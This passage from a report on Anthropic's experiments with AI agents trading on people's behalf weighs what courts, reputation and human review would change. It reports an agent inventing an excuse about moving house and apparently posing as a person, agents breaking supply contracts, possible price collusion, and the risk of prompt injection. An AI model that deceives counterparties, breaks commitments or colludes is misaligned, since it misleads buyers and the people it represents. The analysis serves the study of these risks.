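Project Deal is the closest of these experiments to ordinary commerce. Its agents listed more than 500 items, and 46% of the participants said they would pay for such a service. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered. Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend and did not try to make the market especially competitive. A market of strangers would give people more reason to mislead each other's agents.

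The agents were also sometimes unclear about their own role. While arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, one agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the agent was playing the part of a person online. The made-up excuse did no harm, but a made-up claim about the condition of a used car could cost a buyer a lot of money.

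The data from German petrol stations are stronger field evidence about prices, but they do not cover language models. The only evidence that language models could harm customers in the same way comes from laboratory experiments.

### What the experiments leave out

Real markets have courts, reputations, long relationships and people who check what an agent has done. Anthropic points out that agents do not yet have good equivalents of these. Adding them would probably improve many, but not all, of the outcomes in the experiments.

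The law would help most where agents break their promises, as they did with many of the supply contracts that nobody enforced. But few people would go to court over a $20 purchase. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no legal framework yet for models that make deals on people's behalf, so it may also be unclear who is responsible when an agent breaks a promise.

Reputation lets a buyer avoid a seller that has cheated before, but only if agents notice who is unreliable, which some models do much better than others. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent used reports from four sources to make choices such as which route to take. Nobody had warned the agent that one source sometimes lied, but the agent could find the liar by comparing overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

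Long relationships could improve the results of the bargaining experiments, because they give a buyer and a seller a reason to treat each other well. But they also give two competing sellers a reason not to start a price war, which could worsen the results of the pricing experiments.

Human review would catch some control failures. Project Deal had no such review, and Anthropic says it does not think agents should work this way in practice. The man who already owned the snowboard would have stopped the purchase. But the owner of the folding bike might well have approved the cheaper sale, without knowing that a better agent could get more. Review would help even less against collusion, because the person who checks the prices may work for the firm that profits from them. It is also too slow for agents that send dozens of requests per second.

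Real losses give people a reason to replace a bad agent, which should reduce the control failures they can see. The same pressure could also speed up a race to the bottom over shared resources. Larger sums would attract more manipulation. Anthropic expects sellers to design offers to catch an agent's attention, and warns of prompt injection and similar tricks. The volunteers in Project Deal had little reason to try such manipulation on their colleagues.
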